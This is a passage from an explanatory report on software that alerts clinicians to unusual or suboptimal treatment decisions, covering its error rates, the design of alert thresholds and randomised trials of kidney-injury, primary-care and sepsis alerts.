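A decision can look odd for a short time because the patient's condition is changing. The software therefore scored each decision twice, against the snapshot before it and against the next morning's, and used the lower score. If leaving out heparin scores 0.95 on Monday but only 0.30 on Tuesday, because the patient's blood count has dropped, the alert score is 0.30. This removes some false alerts but delays every alert until the next morning.

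Hauskrecht and colleagues kept only the 61% of models that predicted doctors' decisions reasonably well. They chose 222 alerts on 100 patients and showed each alert to three of 15 physicians with experience of such patients. They counted an alert as useful if at least two of the three thought it was.

| Type of alert | Useful, all alerts | Useful, alert score of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
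| Drug continued unexpectedly | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Drug not given | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All | 121 of 222 (55%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

One useful alert flagged a missing order for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone the patient had taken before surgery. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, and nobody renewed it when the patient stayed longer. A false alert recommended heparin for a patient two days after heart surgery. Patients normally get heparin at that point, but this one was back in the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the software didn't use. Other false alerts occurred when doctors had chosen a less common but acceptable treatment or replaced a drug with a substitute.

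The 55% is probably higher than a working system would achieve, because the researchers favored alerts with high scores. Only 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts were useful. Most of the high-scoring alerts concerned missing laboratory tests, which are often less serious than a missing drug. Among the drug alerts, 52% of those scoring 0.8 or more were useful, compared with 42% of the rest. Only 29 drug alerts scored that high, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

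The reviewers often disagreed about which alerts were useful. Depending on the pair, two physicians gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of the alerts they both reviewed. They also reviewed only decisions that the software had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many errors the software missed.

In 2016 the group published a larger test on the records of 24,658 intensive care patients. Eighteen clinicians reviewed 240 alerts and judged between 44% and 71% of them correct, with a higher share when the software was set to send fewer alerts. *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a related paper from the same group, estimates that a working system would send 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. That would be 11 to 19 a day in a 20-bed unit.

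A randomised trial of these alerts began in Pittsburgh's intensive care units in June 2025. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes an extra step in which an intensive care clinician compares each alert with the patient's record and contacts the treating team only if the alert seems relevant. According to another copy of the entry, from Syfrah (2025), the clinicians review about 30 alerts per unit per day and pass on about 5. The entry doesn't explain why they withhold the rest. If they withhold most of them as irrelevant, the software's unfiltered alerts are much less useful than the 2013 figures suggest, and the hospital is paying a clinician to filter them.

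Alerts can also have a more modest aim than finding errors. In *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, an early paper from Pittsburgh, Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues aim to point out treatment choices "that warrant additional consideration". By that standard, the heparin alert was reasonable, although it took up a doctor's time with a question that was easy to answer.

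### MedAware's prescribing alerts

MedAware, an Israeli company, sells software that applies the same idea to prescriptions. According to *Better medicine through machine learning*, such software learns from past records what is likely in a given context and flags, for example, a drug dose that would be very improbable for the patient.

Gordon Schiff and colleagues compared MedAware's alerts with patients' charts. By the same account, three-quarters of the alerts were valid, and three-quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful. About 56% of all alerts were therefore useful, almost the same as the 55% in Pittsburgh.

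*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, where the system generated 10,668 alerts. In a random sample, 92% were accurate according to the structured data in the record, such as drug lists and laboratory values, but only 79.7% were clinically valid, so some alerts matched the record without being clinically valid. The hospitals' existing software would not have generated 68.2% of the alerts.

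These two evaluations depended on reviewers' judgements, but a third, by Segal and colleagues, used the system in clinical practice. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports that the system analysed 78,017 prescriptions and generated 282 alerts (0.4%). Doctors changed or stopped 135 of the prescriptions. The review *Machine learning for medication error detection* lists a 2019 study of MedAware in Ramat Gan, Israel, as prospective but limited to one centre and a restricted group of patients.

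A changed prescription is better evidence for an alert than a reviewer's opinion, because it shows that a doctor who knew the patient took the alert seriously. It doesn't prove that the original prescription was wrong or that the patient benefited. The figures count only alerts, so they leave out any errors the software missed. Segal and colleagues didn't describe the machine learning, probably for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't easily check how the software works.

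### Why most alerts can be false

Most decisions are right, and this makes it hard to keep alerts useful. Suppose doctors make 1,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Software flags 80% of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones:

True alerts: 20 × 80% = 16

False alerts: 980 × 5% = 49

Three out of four alerts are false, even though the software classifies almost 95% of the decisions correctly. In general,

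share of alerts that are true = (p × c) ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of errors caught and f is the false alarm rate.

| Wrong decisions | Errors caught | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 5% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
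| 2% | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 51% |

Software that is useful in a unit where errors are common can be a nuisance in one where they are rare. If it is piloted in the worst-performing unit, it will therefore seem more useful than it will be elsewhere.

In the last row, the hospital has raised the threshold for an alert. The number of false alerts falls from 49 to 10, but the software misses 10 errors instead of 4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors and the interruptions do. Sending all 65 alerts in the first row is worthwhile if catching one error prevents more harm than about three false alerts cause, as it obviously does when the error is a fatal overdose. But the harm from a false alert isn't fixed, because alert fatigue can make doctors pay less attention to the 16 true alerts.

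Serious errors may occur in far fewer than 2% of prescriptions. Doctors changed 135 prescriptions after a MedAware alert. If those were the errors, the other 147 alerts were false, a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. A 5% rate would have produced about 3,900 false alerts on the same prescriptions. Software that checks every prescription in a hospital must therefore rarely flag an ordinary one.

### Building a value alert

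The simplest value alert compares two predicted rewards:

gap = Q(s, policy's choice) − Q(s, doctor's choice)

The hospital first needs to set a minimum gap, such as 5 percentage points of survival, below which an alert isn't worth the interruption. An alert that fires whenever the gap is above zero is useless, because some treatment always has the highest predicted reward, even if the margin is tiny.

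A large gap can arise by chance when there are few cases, so the rule should use a cautious estimate, such as the lower end of the gap's 95% confidence interval. It should also require that doctors chose the recommended treatment often enough in the same patient state, for example in at least 5% of past decisions. The two checks overlap, but the second is useful because a model can produce a narrow interval even when it has very little data on a treatment.

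The table applies these checks to the heart bypass patient's state and to the example of 100 patients. It uses simple survival rates instead of the full predicted rewards, and an interval suited to small samples.

| | Heart bypass state | 100 patients | 10,000 patients in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived after the policy's choice | 6 of 6 | 27 of 30 | 2,700 of 3,000 |
| Survived after the doctor's choice | 148 of 161 | 56 of 70 | 5,600 of 7,000 |
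| Gap | 8 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Lower end of the gap | −31 points | −7 points | +8.5 points |
| Past decisions that match the policy's choice | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Alert? | No | No | Yes |

A rule based only on the gap would have sent an alert in all three cases. The extra checks stop the alert about the bypass patient, whose doctors were right. They also stop the alert in the 100-patient case, but only because the sample is small. With 10,000 patients, the alert passes every check but is still bad advice, because a larger sample doesn't remove confounding.

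The rule can include the sensitivity analysis described earlier. In this example, if unrecorded differences between patients could make the assumed survival rates wrong by up to 20 points, the worst-case gap is 20 points lower. The cautious estimate then falls from +8.5 to −11.5, and the rule raises no alert. However, someone has to choose the 20 points, and choosing a large number every time would stop nearly all value alerts, including the correct ones.

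Finally, an alert must come while the doctor can still change the decision. The AI Clinician's fluid action is the total volume given over four hours, which is known only after the patient has received it. A useful alert would have to compare the policy's recommendation with the doctor's order when the doctor enters it, before treatment begins.

The Pittsburgh method, with its overnight delay, suits alerts about a missing daily drug such as levothyroxine, which a doctor can still prescribe the next morning. Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that 24-hour steps work less well for short-acting emergency drugs such as epinephrine. If a doctor has seen an alert and decided not to act on it, the software should repeat it only after a real change in the patient's condition.

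### Accepting more than one good treatment

Several treatments are often about equally good. Suppose a policy predicts 89% survival with moderate fluid and a low dose of vasopressor, 88% with moderate fluid alone and 81% with neither. If the policy recommends only the best treatment, a doctor who gives moderate fluid alone looks wrong because of a difference of one percentage point, which is probably smaller than the error in the prediction.

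To deal with this, Shengpu Tang and colleagues proposed *set-valued* policies in 2020, which recommend every treatment whose predicted reward is close enough to the highest. With a tolerance of 2 points, the set here contains both treatments with moderate fluid. The doctor can choose between them using factors the model doesn't cover, such as side effects or what the patient wants, and only a choice outside the set is a deviation.

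For a single decision, this triggers the same alerts as a minimum gap of 2 points. But the doctor sees a different message, and an alert that lists two acceptable treatments is easier to fit to the patient than one that recommends a single dose. Small losses can also add up over a hospital stay. Giving up 1 point at each of eighteen four-hour steps could lower the total by up to 18 points. So the software must calculate today's values without assuming that doctors will always pick the best treatment later.

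### A diuretic policy that usually leaves the choice to the doctor

Sometimes a policy should give no advice. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a policy that assesses each morning whether a patient should get a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove more water and so relieves fluid on the lungs. When the predicted outcome is nearly the same with or without the drug, the policy *defers*, meaning that it leaves the decision to the doctor. The study used 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2015 to 2019, in which patients came in through the emergency department and needed oxygen on the first day.

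| What the policy does | States (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Defers to the doctor | 36 |
| Recommends what most doctors did | 22 |
| Recommends what most doctors did not do | 2 |

In the 2019 data, which the researchers kept back for testing, doctors made 53,591 of these daily decisions. Of those, 3,858 (7%) deviated from the policy and would have raised an alert, a little more than one for every two hospital stays.

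About half of these deviations came from two states. In both, the policy always recommended a diuretic, but doctors gave one only about a third of the time. These patients were slightly older than average and had mild kidney problems, which may explain why doctors held back. They also had high levels of a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the patients were carrying too much fluid and might benefit from a diuretic.

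In the 22 states where the policy recommended what most doctors did, an alert would go to a minority of doctors and be supported by both usual practice and predicted survival. In the other two states, it would go to about two-thirds of doctors and be supported only by predicted survival.

Lee and colleagues estimated that the policy would lower deaths in hospital from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. Among stays that included one of the two disputed states, they estimated a fall from 3.8% to 2.2% (a difference of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points). A reduction of about two-fifths is a lot to expect from changing one daily drug decision. Confounding by indication may explain part of the reduction, since doctors may have withheld diuretics from patients who looked dehydrated or close to collapse. Lee and colleagues warn that unrecorded differences between patients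 may remain, and they want a prospective test first.

Deferring also made the policy easier to test. The policy that deferred had an effective sample size of nearly half the 6,805 stays in the test set. When the researchers removed deferral, every version they trained departed so far from the doctors' decisions that the effective sample size fell below 10% of the data, too little for a usable estimate.

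A policy can also defer when it should send an alert. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points, but doctors give it to patients whose risk was already 5 points higher, for reasons the records don't show. The predicted outcomes with and without the drug will then be the same, so the policy will defer and send no alert to a doctor who leaves out a treatment that works.

Lee and colleagues designed the policy to defer when the choice seems not to matter. Software can also defer because the prediction is unreliable. In *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, Qin, Yu and Wang (2025) train five networks to predict the value of each treatment. Their system consults an expert when the standard deviation of the five predictions exceeds roughly 20% of their average. The standard deviation is about 3% of the average for predictions of 58, 59,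 60, 61 and 62, and 51% for 20, 40, 60, 90 and 90.

If rewards run from −100 to +100, a patient with an even chance of survival has an average close to zero, so this ratio becomes very large even when the five networks nearly agree. Networks that learn from the same confounded records can also all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct. Qin and colleagues tested the system only on simulated patients.

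If the software sends no alert, the doctor can't tell whether the policy recommends the same treatment, the estimated difference is too small to matter, or there is too little data to judge. A hospital can avoid this by letting doctors look up the reason.

### Advising only where doctors disagree

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) limits advice to situations in which doctors treat similar patients differently. The researchers studied 15,653 intensive care stays of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, taken from the Boston database MIMIC-III. Each hour, doctors could give fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. The researchers looked for groups of similar patients in which doctors had chosen at least two of these options for more than 10 patients each.

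An analysis of 102,844 hourly records found 19 groups in which several treatments were common. Outside these groups, the model assumes that doctors follow usual practice. This design gives the policy support in the data from the start. It also covers the cases that alerts for unusual decisions miss, because none of the common treatments would trigger one.

There are only 19 recommendations, so doctors can read all of them. Several made sense. In one group of patients with borderline low blood pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements, doctors tended to give vasopressors, but two of the three policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with different rewards recommended no treatment. In two other groups, the recommendation was to give both fluid and vasopressors to patients who had already received high doses. The researchers thought this needed further investigation.

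The most worrying advice was for the two groups of patients with the lowest blood pressure. Doctors were split between options, and two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients and that the software learned that treatment made little difference. An alert based on this recommendation would advise a doctor who was still treating one of the sickest patients in the unit to stop.

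Disagreement among doctors therefore shows where advice might be useful, but it doesn't make the advice right. The researchers don't claim that their policies are correct. They present the 19 recommendations for experts to check before any are used with patients, and the check found advice that should not become an alert.

### When doctors follow only some of the advice

All these rules assume that the best advice is to recommend the best treatment. Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet showed that this isn't always true when doctors follow only some recommendations. In their model, a doctor follows each recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise does what they would have done without it. *Adherence-aware* advice is the advice that gives the best results under those conditions.

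Suppose the best plan for a group of patients is to give a large volume of fluid today and a diuretic tomorrow to remove the excess. Under this plan 95% of patients survive, but only 70% do without the diuretic. Doctors normally give a moderate volume and no diuretic, and 85% survive.

The hospital has 400 such patients, and doctors follow each alert half the time:

| What happens if the software recommends the best plan | Patients | Survivors |
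|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows both alerts | 100 | 95 |
| Doctor gives the large volume but no diuretic | 100 | 70 |
| Doctor ignores the first alert and treats as usual | 200 | 170 |
| Total | 400 | 335 |

If the software sends no alert, all 400 patients in this example get the usual treatment and 340 survive. The best plan would save 380 if every doctor followed it completely. But half the patients who start the plan never get the second step, so recommending it leads to five more deaths than sending no alert. The recommendation does more good than harm only if doctors follow more than 60% of the alerts.

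An ordinary off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if doctors followed the policy at every decision, so it would not reveal this problem. The hospital needs to separately estimate how often doctors will follow the advice, and it can't do this from records made before the alerts existed.

The model treats doctors' choices as random, but a doctor may skip the diuretic because the patient is already short of fluid. If doctors tend to reject advice when it is wrong, partial adherence does less damage than the table shows and may even help. If they reject it because they are busy, the calculation still applies, and the hospital could present both steps as one order so that the doctor accepts or rejects the whole plan at the start.

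## Do alerts about treatment improve care?

No large trial appears to have tested deviation alerts from a policy computed by reinforcement learning. The closest is the Pittsburgh trial that began in 2025, but its alerts flag unusual decisions and come from a model trained to imitate clinicians. The best evidence so far comes from trials of other messages to clinicians: a warning about failing kidneys, specialist advice on treating them, a language model's comments on a clinic visit, and feedback on sepsis care. None of these messages came from a learned clinical policy, but the trials show how doctors react to a message and whether their patients do better, which old records can't show.

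### A warning about kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms, although a blood test shows a rise in creatinine. Many hospitals have introduced automatic alerts, assuming that doctors who notice the injury will treat it better.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a patient's creatinine rose enough, the software randomly assigned them to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could place orders opened the patient's record. Once that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, they stopped seeing the pop-up for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to a list of low-risk tests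 but gave no advice about the individual patient. In the usual-care group, the software logged the alerts without showing them.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Doctors had evidently seen the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered fluid drips for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%. They did not call in kidney specialists more often.

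The overall result hid a worrying difference between hospitals:

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six hospitals | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, the risk of death was 1.82 times as high with the alert as without it (1.22 to 2.72). Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered this to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). The lower death rate in the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance.

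There are two reasons to take the extra deaths seriously. Before the alerts started in these two hospitals, the researchers had already decided to compare hospitals. And in the two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients there had died, the same as in the usual-care group, so the alert group's death rate was the unusual one. However, the comparison is based on 92 deaths, and the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely than the p-value of 0.003 suggests.

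Wilson and colleagues checked whether fluid orders explained the deaths, since extra fluid can harm patients whose kidneys aren't removing it. They also checked drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of the person who got the alert and the number of other alerts. None of these explained the deaths, though there were so few that the checks could have missed a real cause. The researchers suggest several explanations that the trial couldn't test. The alert may have distracted doctors from more important care, or pushed them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of legal trouble. Teaching hospitals may also have more safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses.

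The ethics boards had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent because an informational alert seemed to carry minimal risk. The researchers concluded that this assumption "proved incorrect". They described the hospital comparison as hypothesis-generating, so it doesn't support a conclusion that strong, but it is a good reason to test alerts before installing them everywhere.

### From a warning to specific advice

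Doctors received the alert without advice on what to do. A later trial, *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024), added that advice. A "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist wrote recommendations within an hour of the software detecting an injury, typically three per patient, covering tests, fluids, potassium, acid balance and medication.

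The trial covered 4,003 patients in seven hospitals. The team wrote recommendations for every patient before random assignment, but delivered them to doctors for only half the patients. The researchers could therefore count how many of the undelivered recommendations doctors carried out anyway.

| | Advice delivered | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations carried out within 24 hours | 2,459 of 7,270 (33.8%) | 1,766 of 7,269 (24.3%) |
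| Patients with worse kidney injury, dialysis or death | 19.8% | 18.4% |

Doctors carried out a third of the team's recommendations, but they would have done most of those things without being told. The advice changed what they did for about one recommendation in ten. Without the second group, the hospitals might have credited the team with the whole third.

Patients did no better with the advice. Bad outcomes were 1.4 percentage points more common when it was delivered, with a confidence interval from 1.1 points less common to 3.8 points more common. But delivering the advice led to only about 690 extra actions among roughly 2,000 patients, or about one for every three patients. Even if each extra action had lowered a patient's risk by 3 points on average, the overall benefit would have been about 1 point, which is within the confidence interval. The trial shows that the service as delivered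 had little or no benefit, but not whether patients would have done better if doctors had followed all the advice.

In a statement that HCPLive quoted, Aklilu said the team's future studies would look at patients at high risk of severe injury and at specific types of kidney injury.

Other trials have tested narrower or stronger messages. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) sent alerts about patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse, with a clear recommendation to consider stopping the drug. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), a conference report on the trial of more than 5,000 patients, doctors stopped such drugs more often, but outcomes improved in only one subgroup. This subgroup result calls for the same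 caution as the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert that came with a care bundle, a standard set of steps for doctors to take. Among 2,208 patients, the combination led to more treatment and more diagnoses but no better kidney function. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and with more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

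In a trial at the University of Chicago, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*) used a machine-learning score to find patients at risk before their kidneys failed. A kidney specialist then examined the patient and spoke to the treating team within six hours. Pharmacy Times (2026) reported a null result, but the trial had 180 patients according to ReachMD, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Koyner, one of the investigators, said researchers still need to find out which medication changes help these patients without causing other harms.

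As Koyner's remark suggests, doctors have few proven ways to stop acute kidney injury from getting worse. Better alerts can't change that, so noticing the injury earlier may not help much. Alerts about fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis could have the same problem, because the right treatment there is also uncertain.

### A language model that checked each visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025, Penda gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. Like the critiquing systems of the 1980s, it comments on the clinician's own plan. It bases its comments on written instructions, which include a summary of local guidelines, and on what the model learned in training.

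The software runs a check each time the clinician moves on from an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open the alert or ignore it. A red pop-up means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. Penda raised the threshold for red after the first version produced too many alerts about details missing from patients' histories.

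Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared almost 40,000 visits handled by 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit was in. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to prevent one error |
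|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Much of the disagreement may have been about what counts as an error, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

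The colours matched the physicians' ratings fairly well for treatment. Physicians found errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with a green tick. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

#### Getting clinicians to respond

At first, clinicians with AI Consult barely responded to it. Penda measured the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check still gave a red warning, and ran the tool silently for the other clinicians for comparison. Both groups started at 35–40%.

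Staff who watched clinicians found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once. Later, while encouraging clinicians to use the tool, Penda learned that some of them wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed each of them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to about 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with a red warning on the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned from earlier warnings.

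The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, before the coaching, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 13% afterwards. The two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the effect increased, but the main result reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A hospital that installed similar software without the coaching couldn't count on the same effect.

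The physicians also judged care only from the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, and a doctor who records a normal chest examination looks more careful than one who did the same examination and wrote nothing. This may explain part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, which improved most.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Penda's safety reports contained no cases where the tool's advice had directly caused harm.

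OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, selected the physician raters and employed seven of the 18 authors. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much the company could have influenced the result, but its involvement increased the need for a more independent evaluation.

### The later trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the study's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

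The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same problem, needing emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group the patient was in.

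The trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference changed because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI Consult group, while another had 401 and 1,088. If failure was more common at some clinics, the raw percentages would be misleading.

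The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. They estimate that reliably measuring a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Reviewers again gave better ratings to the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group, with odds ratios of about 1.7. But the specific decisions that the researchers could count did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The share of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure was 4.7% with the tool and 5.5% without it. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they make it harder to assume that better-rated notes meant better treatment.

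The panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no coaching or incentives to use the tool.

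Alerts can help individual patients even when the average outcome doesn't change. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had flagged a problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A few such cases among thousands of visits for coughs and fevers would hardly affect the failure rate, and some missed diagnoses would cause no trouble within 14 days.

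### Feedback after sepsis treatment

American hospitals have to report how often they complete a set of steps for severe sepsis, known as SEP-1. Staff usually check this by reading patients' records, which is slow and expensive. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a trial covering 66 emergency physicians at two hospitals in San Diego. A language model checked the records when patients were discharged, and physicians received feedback on the results.

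Physicians who got feedback completed the steps for 82.9% of their patients, compared with 70.1% for the others, an estimated improvement of 13 percentage points (2.5 to 23.4). The language model's assessments matched those of experts in 92% of cases. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but the trial had only 301 patients and so had little chance of detecting a difference in deaths.

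Most of the improvement was in one step, giving a large initial dose of fluid (30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight). Physicians missed this step for 3 of 180 patients with feedback (1.7%) and 16 of 121 without (13.2%). Boussina and colleagues describe the step as sensitive to documentation, so some of the improvement may reflect better recording rather than more fluid. Giving more fluid wouldn't necessarily help anyway, since the right amount for each patient is an open question in sepsis care.

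The groups were also uneven, with 180 patients in one and 121 in the other. A physician who rated the study for McMaster University's evidence service after publication pointed out that the doctors knew their group, which could have affected their selection of patients. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if each patient had been equally likely to end up in either group, but some doctors see more sepsis patients than others, so the imbalance doesn't prove that doctors selected patients differently. Another rater questioned whether the study was really a cluster-randomised trial. Some of the authors have a commercial interest in this kind of software, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

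### Timing, clear requests and someone to act

| | When the message came | What it recommended | Who could act on it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alert | When someone opened the record | Recording the diagnosis and considering tests | About seven people per patient | Slightly more tests and fluids |
| Kidney action team | Within an hour of detection | About three specific steps | The treating team, through a note in the record | One recommendation in ten |
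| AI Consult | During the visit | A specific correction | The clinician seeing the patient | Better-rated notes |
| Sepsis feedback | At discharge | Completing a fixed set of steps | The same physician, with later patients | 13 points more compliance |

None of these trials showed that patients did better overall. The messages had the smallest effect when it was unclear what to do and who should do it. The kidney alert typically reached seven people, each of whom could assume that someone else would deal with it. The sepsis feedback went to one physician, covered a fixed list of steps, and had a larger effect on those steps. The trials used different measures, so this comparison is rough.

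Timing also matters, and even a fast alert can come too late. In Penda's early tests, AI Consult ran when the patient was sent to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. The sepsis feedback came too late for the patient it concerned and could help only later patients.

In an emergency such as sepsis, a few hours can decide the outcome. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes TREWS, a system that warned doctors about possible sepsis in five hospitals. When doctors confirmed an alert within three hours, patients got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than when doctors dismissed the alert, took longer or didn't respond. The comparison wasn't randomised. Doctors probably confirm the clearest cases fastest, and they would have treated those patients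 quickly anyway.

### Why compliance is not benefit

*Compliance* is how often clinicians do what the rule or the alert recommends. The sepsis trial and the kidney action team's count of recommendations both measured it directly. The first AI Consult study mainly measured *error*, as judged by physicians reading the notes. Only the trials that followed patients could measure *benefit*, such as survival or recovery.

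Complying with an alert helps the patient only if the recommended treatment is better than what the doctor would have done. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the outcome-based rule wrongly recommended treatment B. Suppose alerts persuaded half the doctors who had chosen A to switch, in both mild and severe cases. Compliance with the rule would rise from 30% to 65%, which the hospital could report as a success, but about three more patients would die.

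Even good advice has a small average effect when it changes few decisions. Suppose 9% of patients die, an alert changes treatment for one patient in ten, and the new treatment lowers those patients' risk of death by 5 percentage points. Overall mortality then falls by half a percentage point. A trial would need about 50,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, many times more than any of the trials described here. A smaller trial could show whether alerts change treatment, but their effect on survival would remain uncertain.

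## How often do doctors override alerts, and are they right?

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from medication alerts. Hospital software raises these when a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction, or when the dose looks wrong. The alerts follow fixed rules rather than a learned clinical policy, but they interrupt doctors at the same moment a deviation alert would.

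Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its figures for inappropriate overrides range from 3.2% to over 90%, so an override rate is almost useless for judging whether doctors were right. Only five of the studies measured patient outcomes.

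### Checking overrides against patients' charts

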